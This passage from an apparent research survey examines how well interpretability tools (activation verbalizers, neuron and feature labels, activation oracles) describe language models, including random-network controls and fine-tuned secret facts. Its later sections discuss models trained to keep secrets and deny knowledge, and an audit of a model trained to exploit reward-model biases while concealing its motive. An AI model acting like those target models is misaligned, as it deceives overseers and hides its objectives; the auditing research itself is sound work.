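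The argument shows that a high score doesn't make a claim about purpose true. Šekrst and Geld go further and call the score completely insensitive to such claims, which the argument doesn't show. If a model's activations differ depending on whether it plans to write "rabbit" or "habit", a verbalizer that names the right plan can earn a higher reward than one that names the wrong plan. Šekrst and Geld accept that changing "rabbit" to "mouse" moves the reconstruction, but they reply that the word merely selects a different region of activation space, and that only steering can show whether the state there works as a plan.

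Their case is strongest when a false purpose always accompanies the same kind of state, because it can then help the reconstructor, as other consistent falsehoods do. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Hiskias Dingeto, 2026) makes a similar distinction for individual claims. A claim is grounded if the reconstruction depends on its wording, and true if it matches the source. Dingeto audited 1,517 claims from a released NLA, focusing on those that are grounded but false.

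### Which claims tend to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a reader could use to judge individual claims. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from each description. Haiku then judged how specific each claim was and whether the text supported it. They describe Haiku's judgments as generally reliable, with some mistakes.

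Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, a thematic claim might be that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty. More specific claims name a king or quote a sentence. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the NLA's description of the Korean text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the annals of the dynasty, which the text did not mention.

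Part of the advantage of thematic claims comes from how little they assert. Denamganaï measures the informativeness of a claim $c$ by

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c),$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations it is true of. "The model is processing text" is always true and has an informativeness of zero. With logarithms to base 2, a claim that is true of one activation in four has 2 bits, and one that is true of one in a thousand has about 10. An auditor who trusts only broad themes will make fewer mistakes but will also learn less, and a theme is usually the easiest thing to get from the transcript.

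Claims that the NLA repeated across positions were also more likely to be true. To measure repetition, the researchers had the NLA describe each of a text's final 10 tokens. They then checked how many of the nine earlier descriptions also made a given claim from the last one. But neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so ten appearances of a claim are much weaker evidence than ten independent reports. If the verbalizer tends to associate any Korean chronicle with one famous king, it may repeat that mistake at every position. Counting repetitions also favours content that persists across positions, such as a text's subject. A correct description of a plan that shows up only at a line break would fail this test.

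Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more harm on average than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated false claims. Both differences were noisy within individual transcripts, so they regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any one claim. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text, and that removing true claims does the most harm because they are the closest on average. They reason that a measure of truth would penalise related and unrelated falsehoods equally.

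The researchers expected that if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training would gradually remove the false ones, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. One possible explanation is that a wrong guess can still improve reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer can tell from an activation that the text concerns a Joseon king, but not which one. Naming any Joseon king may bring the reconstruction closer than naming none, so training would reward a wrong guess over leaving the name out.

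### Claims about the model's thinking

All of these results concern claims about the input text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note. The restriction is practical, because a judge can check whether a text mentions King Jungjong by reading it, but checking whether Claude suspects it is being tested would require a record of what Claude suspects, and no such record exists. Denamganaï connects this to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to find out what a model knows when nobody can independently check its reports.

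Claims about the model's thinking may have a different error rate from claims about the text. The warm start trained the verbalizer to imitate Claude's guesses about what a language model would attend to, so statements about plans or suspicions may be habits of style that reconstruction never corrected. But a strong intention might be easier to read from an activation than the name of a minor character. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for uncheckable ones. This is a sensible precaution, but the bound is not guaranteed to hold, and they note that the two rates may differ.

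The two kinds of truth can also conflict. In the earlier example of the detective story, the target model had picked the wrong suspect, and the description correctly reported that choice. A judge who compares the description with the story would mark it as false, although it is true of the model. The judge would also mark a description as true if it named the real murderer, even if the verbalizer had worked out the answer itself and the description was false of the model. Checking descriptions against the text therefore measures how reliably they describe the text. An auditor who discards every claim the text doesn't support may also discard claims that reveal the model's own mistakes and conclusions.

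Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs report identifying clauses and claims about purpose in separate fields, so readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports. They also propose marking claims about purpose as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already recommend checking hypotheses from NLAs by other methods. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, that advice is hardest to follow for hidden objectives and strategic deception, because there is no independent record of the truth for a production model.

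### Training against false claims

Several proposals would change what the verbalizer is rewarded for. Denamganaï suggests a training objective that also compares true descriptions with rival ones. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* attributes part of the problem to requiring a single reconstruction, and proposes an alternative called Flow-NLA. With squared error, the best single guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose the activations that fit "a legal question" point north, south, east and west equally often. A more specific description might narrow them to north and south, but the average would still be zero. The reconstructor can't make a better guess, so the extra detail adds no reward even though it is true and rules out half of the possibilities.

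Zhao and colleagues reward accuracy about the text directly. To train the inverter described earlier, they score its candidate reconstructions of a passage, pair the best with the worst, and make the better one more likely. Questions about the gist and the details of the passage count for 35% of the score each. The remaining 30% is an anchor score, which compares the set $A$ of names and numbers in the passage with the set $\hat A$ in the reconstruction:

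$$\text{anchor score} = \frac{2\,|A \cap \hat A|}{|A| + |\hat A|}.$$

If the passage contains Alice, Paris and 2024, and the reconstruction contains Alice and London, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. Both the missing items and the invented one lower the score.

In a test on a small model, one round of this training raised the gist score from 0.25 to 0.33 and the detail score from 0.34 to 0.40. Training only on the winning candidates hardly helped, so the contrast between good and bad reconstructions mattered. The anchor score did not improve, going from 0.232 to 0.228, so the reconstructions conveyed more of the meaning but were no more accurate on names and numbers.

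The clearest evidence about invention comes from 250 one-sentence clinical summaries of ten fictional patients, which Zhao and colleagues used to compare their inverter with other verbalizers:

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| Inverter before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
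| Inverter after preference training | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| No text or activation | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The inverter's answers contain far fewer invented names, mostly because they give no name. Preference training didn't cause the reduction, since the rate of invented names was even lower before it, at 6%. Much of the benefit probably comes from separating reading the activation from answering the question. LatentQA and activation oracles receive the question "What is the patient's name?" together with the activation, and nearly always supply a name. Zhao and colleagues' answering model receives only the reconstructed text, and it invented no names when given no text. Preference training also made the answers about age and sex worse, and the answers about sex were then no more accurate than those given without any text.

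For an auditor, a missing name is usually less harmful than an invented one, and an explicit reconstruction is easier to check. But every score in these experiments compares the output with the passage, so fewer false claims mean that the output restates the passage more accurately or omits more. They are not evidence that it contains more functional information.

The anchor score can penalise functional information. Suppose the target model has read "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is" and is about to write "Austin". A reconstruction that mentions only Dallas gets a perfect score of 1, while one that also mentions Austin gets 2/3, because Austin does not occur in the passage. Training of this kind can therefore teach an inverter to leave out a correct prediction of the model's output.

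## Descriptions of neurons and features in trained and random networks

Researchers also describe single components of a network. These labels have to hold for every text the model might read, so they can't restate one passage. A label can still restate a token, as in "activates on the word 'lion'". That label describes text, and it may be entirely accurate without revealing anything about what the component does.

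Most labels describe neurons or features. A neuron is one unit inside a feed-forward block. At each token it takes a single value, its activation, and adds that value times a fixed vector to the residual stream. A feature comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild activation vectors as

$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are learned directions, usually far more numerous than the dimensions of $h$, and only a few of the strengths $f_j$ differ from zero at any one token. Each direction, together with the rule for its strength, is a feature. Many researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons often activate on several unrelated kinds of text.

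### How a component gets its label

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the target model over a large body of text and collect the passages where the component activates most strongly.
2. Show these passages to a language model, with the activations marked, and have it write a short label.
3. Give the label to a judge model, have it predict where the component activates, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

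The third step has several versions. In simulation scoring, the judge predicts the activation strength for every token, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real strengths. This takes a lot of compute, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced tests that need less. In detection, the judge picks out the passages that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those are the activating tokens.

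The procedure goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and score its own labels by simulation. Just over 1,000 labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and Bills and colleagues described most of these neurons as not very interesting. Later that year, Huang and colleagues tested the labels more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal role that the labels implied.

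Scores also depend on the passages used. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports much lower scores on randomly chosen fragments than on a mixture that included the strongest activations. SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. Scores on random fragments probably understate how good a label is, because a rarely active feature leaves little activation to predict.

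A label can do well on all these scores while only naming a word in the text. Suppose a neuron activates only on "lion" and its label is "the token 'lion'". On the sentence "The lion slept near another lion", its activations are 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 and 8. A judge with only the label predicts 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation is 0.997, and the label would do just as well at detection.

What the neuron does to the model is a separate matter. On text $x$ it adds

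$$a(x)\,w$$

to the residual stream, where $a(x)$ is its activation and $w$ its fixed output vector. That vector might make "mane" more likely as the next word, or "King", or it might suppress both. The score depends only on $a(x)$. Since $w$ affects only what happens after the neuron has activated, a researcher could replace it with any other vector, or with zero, and the label's score on the same passages would stay exactly the same. A label of this type is input-side: it describes when a component activates. An output-side label describes what the component adds.

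### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If a good score needs only the tokens, then an untrained network should also yield good labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

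| Version | Weights in the layers | Vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | As trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | As trained |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
| Step 0 | Pythia's actual starting weights | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
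| Noise control | As trained | A new random vector at every occurrence |

They trained SAEs for each version on 100 million tokens of web text, at every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They randomly drew 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and acted as the judge, mainly in the fuzzing test and secondarily in the detection test.

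The trained model and the three random versions got similar scores, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was clearer in the smallest model, whose random versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Heap and colleagues, that label scores separated trained from random one-layer networks.

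Two standard measures of an SAE's quality, explained variance and the angle between the real and reconstructed activations, followed the same pattern. On these, the random versions were mostly closer to the trained model than to the noise control. A third standard measure, how much worse the network predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, isn't useful for this comparison because a random network predicts text badly either way.

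The result held with a billion training tokens for two of the models, with several SAE sizes, and with five random seeds for the smallest model. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia, Heap and colleagues also trained a deliberately small SAE, with only twice as many features as dimensions and four features active at a time. It reconstructed activations clearly worse than the full-sized SAE, yet its labels scored about as well, which is an especially strong reason to doubt label scores as a measure of quality. However, the experiments cover only one model family and one labelling model, and 100 features is a small sample from an SAE with many thousands.

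The labels show how a score like this comes about. In the version of the largest model that kept only the trained embeddings, one feature from layer 24 activated on "tasks" in all its top passages, including the tasks of website users and of mitochondria. Llama's label described nouns for "tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished", often in a professional setting. Every layer of the network was random, so the idea of a job came from Llama, even though the label reads like a concept. At step 0, another feature activated on "trainers". Its label began with people who train others, although one of the top passages was an advertisement for running shoes.

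### Measuring abstractness

Heap and colleagues had expected the random networks to yield simpler features, and they measured simplicity by how many different tokens a feature activates on. For each feature, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation, over its top passages, that falls on token type $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that activates only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight different tokens has 3.

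In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it tended to be lower, and features did not become more complex in later layers. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its features activated on many different tokens, with no pattern a label could describe. High entropy therefore indicates abstractness only when the label also predicts the activations.

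That combination did distinguish the trained network from the random ones. In the random versions of the largest model, features that activated on a wider range of tokens generally had lower-scoring labels. The trained model also had features that activated on many different tokens and still matched their labels. An average over all features hides these features because single-token features score well in both networks.

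Heap and colleagues call the entropy measure preliminary, and it can overstate or understate how abstract a feature is. A feature that activates equally on "lion", "lions", "Lion" and "Lions" gets 2 bits but is no more abstract than one that activates on "lion" alone. A feature that activates on "trainers" only when the word means shoes gets 0 bits, even though it must use the context. Comparing occurrences of the same token, as in the shuffle restricted to matching tokens, would detect this use of context.

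### What a random network preserves

Random layers scramble an activation but leave information about the text in it. The token's starting vector $e_i$ remains part of the residual stream and is the same each time the token occurs, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. Random attention also mixes in some information about earlier tokens.

A short calculation shows why structure survives random weights. Suppose a few active properties out of a long list $z$ generate each input, as $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $D$ assigns a direction to every property and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

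$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon.$$

The list $z$ has not changed, but each property has a new direction. An SAE can be trained to find the new directions in the same way as the old ones, though it may not find them all. In toy data with 512 properties packed into 256 dimensions, Heap and colleagues saw near-perfect recovery when the SAE had enough features and the right pressure towards sparsity. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a different synthetic test.

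Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so the calculation is only part of the explanation. Heap and colleagues passed the toy data through a small random network and found that an SAE needed only slightly fewer active features to rebuild the outputs than it did when the inputs were plain noise. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia. But sparse structure was not enough for good labels, since the labels failed in the noise control, where a token had no stable vector.

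A random network is a useful content control because it has learned no facts and can't plan a rhyme. An accurate label for one of its features can therefore describe only the text and what the random layers do with it. The random network's label score estimates how much of a trained network's score needs no learned computation. The control label for each token type serves a similar purpose for a predictor. Randomising the whole network gives a cleaner control than keeping the trained embeddings, which already contain learned similarities between words.

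A tie with the random network does not show that the trained network's features are token detectors, and Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion. The trained network can also do better without its labels containing privileged or functional information. For example, recognising a legal contract takes training, so a feature for contracts would beat the random network, but anyone who reads the passage can see that it is a contract. A capable text reader is the stricter baseline for testing whether a label contains such information.

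### Random directions and output-side labels

To test whether a neuron or feature is special, researchers can also keep the trained network and replace the component with a random direction in its activations. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* compares learned features with random directions, neurons and principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. The first 30 or so of 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest were no more interpretable than neurons.

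Learned features beat random directions there, but each learned feature had a threshold that removed weak activations, which gave it an advantage because strong activations are easier to label. Without the threshold, learned features still seemed significantly better than random directions, so removing weak activations did not account for the whole difference.

Paulo and colleagues applied the same control to effects on the output. They intervened on features and scored how well an English interpretation explained the change in the model's predictions. For comparison, they built an SAE from 131,072 random directions and shuffled the interpretations among features. All the scores were low in early layers. In later layers, the effects of learned features became easier to explain, while those of random features remained uninterpretable. This test is stricter than detection because a direction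 can't pass it just because the token is still recoverable from the activation.

A label based on the text that activates a neuron can differ from one based on the neuron's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated label, written from the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to mix cybersecurity with the Bible when judged by its inputs, but its output is the same name both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

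"Adds 'John'" is functional information but not privileged, because a reader of either prompt would also expect the name. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare neurons' responses to text with simple content baselines. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they generally did better than keyword or similarity search, so they respond to more than the presence of certain words.

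### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

In October 2026, three years after the GPT-2 XL project, its co-author Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable without an SAE. He now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimated that nearly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, according to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026). A neuron's poles are its strongly positive and strongly negative activations, which push the output in opposite directions. The earlier project had interpreted only 1.7% of neurons, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The two figures come from different models and measure different things, and thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* against reading them as a like-for-like improvement. Neel Nanda of Google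 DeepMind objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely.

Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these selectively used parts of the model raised the loss by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This gives some support to labels based on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, although a small rise in average loss could hide a large effect on rare behaviour.

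They then looked at each neuron's subcircuits, which consist of the earlier neurons that drive it and the later neurons that use its output. Clustering these subcircuits gives the neuron's modes, each with its own computational function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. For example, one neuron's main mode concerns Colorado and a rare one concerns tornadoes. Because the modes depend on how later neurons use the output, they can distinguish firings with different functions even when the text looks alike.

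A clustering method will find some grouping for any direction, so Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines. The small number of modes is evidence about neurons only if random directions cluster less neatly.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which then went through four tests:

- **Detection.** A judge model with the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text. This test concerns inputs only.
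- **Mode classification.** The test concerns which of a neuron's modes a firing belongs to. Subcircuits define the modes, so the correct answer is functional. But where the modes go with different subjects, such as Colorado and tornadoes, the text may be enough to sort them.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where it fires strongly. Removing the neuron damages the model's predictions, and the simulated activations recovered 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
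- **Input synthesis.** From the descriptions, a model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This again concerns inputs, but it is harder to pass by describing an accident of the corpus.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any topical label can distinguish its own passages from random ones. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages that make it fire and on passages that don't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. A harder test would use passages that contain the neuron's usual words but don't make it fire.

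Simulation comes closest to a test of function, because it weights each error by how much the error affects the model's predictions. But the description only has to predict $a(x)$. The researchers put the simulated value back into the network, which multiplies it by the real output vector $w$. A perfect simulation from "the token 'lion'" would therefore repair all the damage that can be repaired, whether the neuron promotes "mane" or "King". The 73% is good evidence that the descriptions capture when a neuron fires, in the cases where firing affects the model's predictions, but it does not test whether they state the neuron's effect correctly. To test that, a judge would have to predict from the description which words become less likely when the neuron is switched off.

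testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied to Goodfire by asking which texts the results rest on, and whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than "just reading the prompt". The proposed test cases include gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt itself. On such texts a reader has less experience to draw on, so a description of the neurons has more room to add something. The conditional comparison used for probes could measure this, with the prompt as the baseline and the model's next output as the label.

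## Tests with knowledge that is absent from the text

A description can't restate what the text doesn't contain, so researchers can fine-tune a fact or a goal into the target model, keep it out of the prompt, and check whether it appears in the descriptions. Torrielli and colleagues, for example, audited models with secret words.

This design rules out the text as the source of a correct answer, but the answer could still come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. As in the example of Alice's country, the verbalizer may recover only a name from the activation and then supply the associated fact from its training. It may also guess, for instance answering "Portugal" because a name sounds Portuguese. The answer is evidence about the target model only if the verbalizer could not have produced it in either way.

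### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built a dataset, PersonaQA, to control for the verbalizer's own knowledge. They made up 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, then fine-tuned the target model on these texts. In the test, the target model processes only "My name is" and a name, and the verbalizer has to supply one of that person's attributes.

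The dataset has three versions:

- In the correlated version, the attributes suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the names and attributes are the same, but the pairings are random. Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the invented version, the names and attributes are new words or phrases. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

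Anyone could guess many of the correlated facts from the name. The shuffled facts work like Hewitt and Liang's control labels, because only someone who has learned the pairings can do better than chance. The invented facts are practically impossible to guess, even by luck.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the six attributes:

| Version | Text alone | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
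|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The target model had learned the invented facts. When Li and colleagues prompted it directly, its accuracy ranged from 50% on board games to 92% on music genres, while a copy not trained on those facts scored zero. But neither verbalizer recovered any of the invented attributes. The result was the same with Ministral 8B, except for a Patchscopes output that happened to contain the answer inside a longer word.

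The correlated version shows how a verbalizer can beat a reader of the full text without reading privileged information from the activations. LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time on Llama and 100% on Ministral, compared with 36% and 3% for the text reader. But the text reader often refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit, while LatentQA had learned to answer briefly. When the pairings were random, LatentQA's accuracy on countries fell to 3% on Llama and 1% on Ministral.

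Li and colleagues then compared LatentQA's answers with the original facts, in which the attributes suit the names, instead of the shuffled facts that the target model had learned. On countries, 94% of the answers matched the original facts. So when a target model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the verbalizer usually named the country that his name suggests. It evidently recovered something about the name from the activations, but it took the country from its own associations.

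Patchscopes did best on the shuffled sports (0.24) and board games (0.27). These scores probably come from guessing, since Patchscopes gets 32 attempts at each question and there are few popular sports to guess from. Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times each, without activations, and counted a question as correct if any attempt was right. It scored 0.19 on both topics.

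A score of exactly zero on the invented people is harder to interpret. To get "Zephyrball" right, a verbalizer would have to produce a word it had never seen, so one that correctly detected an unfamiliar ball game would still have scored zero. The activation may also not have contained the fact. The target model stores the fact in its weights, but nothing in "My name is Gravos Brixuna" requires the model to retrieve a favourite sport.

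### When the verbalizer learns the same facts

Li and colleagues next trained the verbalizer on part of the invented world. They made up 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They trained the target model on all 200 people and the verbalizer on 160 of them before its usual LatentQA training, then used the other 40 for the test. In a further experiment, they reversed the setup by pairing a verbalizer trained on the invented people with an ordinary Llama that was not.

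| Target model | Verbalizer | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the people | Knows nothing of the invented world | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Knows the people | Knows the invented world, but not the people tested | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Knows nothing of the invented world | Knows the people | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The clearest result is in the last row, where the target model contained none of these facts. A verbalizer that output only the target's knowledge would have scored zero, but both methods did about as well as with a target model that contained the facts about everyone.

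Li and colleagues conclude from the middle row that a verbalizer may succeed because its knowledge overlaps with the target's, rather than because it decodes the activations faithfully. But the verbalizer had learned only the vocabulary of the invented world, and nothing about the 40 people in the test. With at most ten values per attribute, picking one at random is right at least 10% of the time, and always naming the most common value does better still. Patchscopes also gets many attempts. Much of the rise from zero may therefore come from guessing among fewer possible values.

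They also trained a simple linear classifier on the target's activations for the 160 people. It averaged 0.25 on the other 40, about the same as LatentQA. They think its score is more likely than LatentQA's to reflect the activations, because the classifier has no knowledge of its own. But it can learn which values are common and predict those, so its score doesn't show that the activations held much information about the 40 people. The missing comparison is the verbalizer's score on the same 40 people with a target model that had never learned about them.

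### Oracles that recover fine-tuned facts

Karvonen and colleagues got more encouraging results from activation oracles in December 2025. They trained each oracle on an original model's activations, then applied it without further training to fine-tuned copies of that model. The oracle's weights therefore could not contain the facts it had to find.

One of their tests uses a rebuilt PersonaQA with 100 people. They used only the shuffled version, which prevents guessing from names but limits the answers to words the oracle has already learned. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for an oracle with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but the broader mixture made no clear difference.

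Many of the attributes belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so giving the same answer every time would often score 3% to 5%. An oracle that scores 14% is probably getting some information from the activations. But the comparison with an untrained verbalizer overstates how much information it gets, because training also teaches an oracle to answer briefly and to name a plausible value. Some sports are also far more common than others. Researchers could measure this effect by testing the same oracle on activations from the original model, which had never learned about these people.

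The secret-keeping tests give stronger evidence. Karvonen and colleagues tested models that Cywiński and others had earlier trained to use a piece of information but never reveal it. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B play the word game Taboo, each hinting at a different secret word. The researchers demanded the word from each model, which refused to give it, and asked the oracle what the secret word in the text was.

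The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Every version received the same prompts, as in the audit by Torrielli and colleagues, and the oracle received the same question each time. An oracle that ignored the differences between the models' activations would therefore have scored at most 5% on average.

In another test, the target model had learned to assume one gender for the user, male or female, and to deny knowing it. The oracle identified the gender 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A third test used Llama 3.3 70B, trained to follow a hidden instruction. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. This result is weaker evidence for privileged information because the prompt contains the instruction in base64, which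 ordinary software can decode. The oracle may be reporting text from the prompt that the target model has decoded.

The other secrets are also not strictly privileged if prompting can extract them. The earlier researchers' best method without access to the model's internals was to start a sentence such as "The secret is" in the user's turn and let the model finish it. Oracles matched or beat this method on two of the three tests, but it beat them on the third. The PersonaQA facts are even easier to extract, since the fine-tuned models answered open questions about them with more than 80% accuracy. These tests can show that an oracle reads learned information from activations, but an auditor would not always need an oracle to get that information.

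Karvonen and colleagues also used subtraction to remove the text's influence. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky investments or dangerous sports, then gave a fine-tuned model and its original the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The oracle received the difference between the two models' activations. Since both models had processed the same words, most of the content from the text should cancel out. An auditing agent read ten of the oracle's descriptions, questioned both models and guessed the subject of the fine-tuning.

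Its reports averaged 2 out of 5, the score for naming roughly the right topic. An established method for analysing such differences scored the same, and agents that could only talk to the models scored slightly lower. Higher scores required noticing that the model was misaligned or that something was wrong with it, but only one of the six models regularly misbehaved outside its topic.

### Why the two studies differ

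The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Li and colleagues' scores of zero come from tests on invented people, which Karvonen and colleagues did not run. On shuffled facts, LatentQA averaged 4% in the first study and the oracles averaged 14% in the second. The studies used different people, models and scoring rules, so the verbalizers may not account for the whole gap.

Training data explains some of the difference in results. Karvonen and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B oracle on the LatentQA data alone, and it did poorly on both PersonaQA and the secret words. Adding the classification questions and the task of predicting nearby text improved results greatly. But on the three secret-keeping tests with Gemma and Llama, training on the LatentQA data alone was enough to match the best earlier methods that use a model's internals. The success of this training depended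 heavily on the settings, so a few unlucky choices could make a method look incapable. On the gender test, accuracy was 91% at the best learning rate and 65% at the second best.

The two studies also use activations from different layers. Li and colleagues average over layers 1 to 15 of 32, while Karvonen and colleagues use a layer halfway through the model. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did substantially worse on classification tasks when the activations came from the first tenth of the layers. They suggest this may be because early layers contain less of the relevant information, or because the oracles weren't trained on them.

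The target model's task may matter more than any of this. A model that plays Taboo has one secret word that affects every reply, and responding to the prompt requires that word. Processing "My name is Ahmed Hassan" doesn't require retrieving a favourite drink. Karvonen and colleagues got their best results on secret words from the activation where the model's reply begins, which is where the model needs the word to give a hint.

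They also found that the fine-tuned models' PersonaQA knowledge depended on how the question was asked. The models could name the sport a person liked, but when asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether it was hockey, they were right only about 55% of the time. If a model can use a fact only in response to one form of question, the fact may not be in its activations the rest of the time. Oddly, the oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models themselves.

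Both sets of results are consistent with the idea that verbalizers can sometimes report learned information that the target model is using at that moment, but rarely information that it only stores in its weights. Neither study tests this directly. A direct test could compare "My name is Ahmed Hassan" with a prompt that leads the model to use information about sport without naming a sport.

### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

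Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended the design from facts to goals. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier project had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its developers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that lists 52 such biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why it did so.

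The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its tools varied between runs. To succeed, it had to show that the target model had knowledge of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Observing a bias in the model's output, such as chocolate repeatedly appearing in recipes, was not enough.

Agents that could talk to the model and read NLA descriptions, but had no access to its training data, managed to identify this root cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier tools had not done so reliably. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and ran the NLA across the response. Some descriptions labelled the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders, also trained without the Oxford documents, didn't reliably help in any of the toolsets tested. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for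 the idea of reward-model bias.

Whether the NLA helped depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search only the pretraining documents, it often looked up "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately, so the NLA added nothing. When it could also search the data from later training, it spent most of its effort there and won less often, and the NLA helped again. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that the agents found in any condition.

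A judge model decided which reports won. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an earlier rubric so that evidence from the model's internals would count, then adjusted it until the judge's grades agreed with their own on 22 reports. Counting this evidence makes it easier for agents with tools that read internals to win. But sparse autoencoders also read internals, so the change doesn't explain why only the NLA helped.

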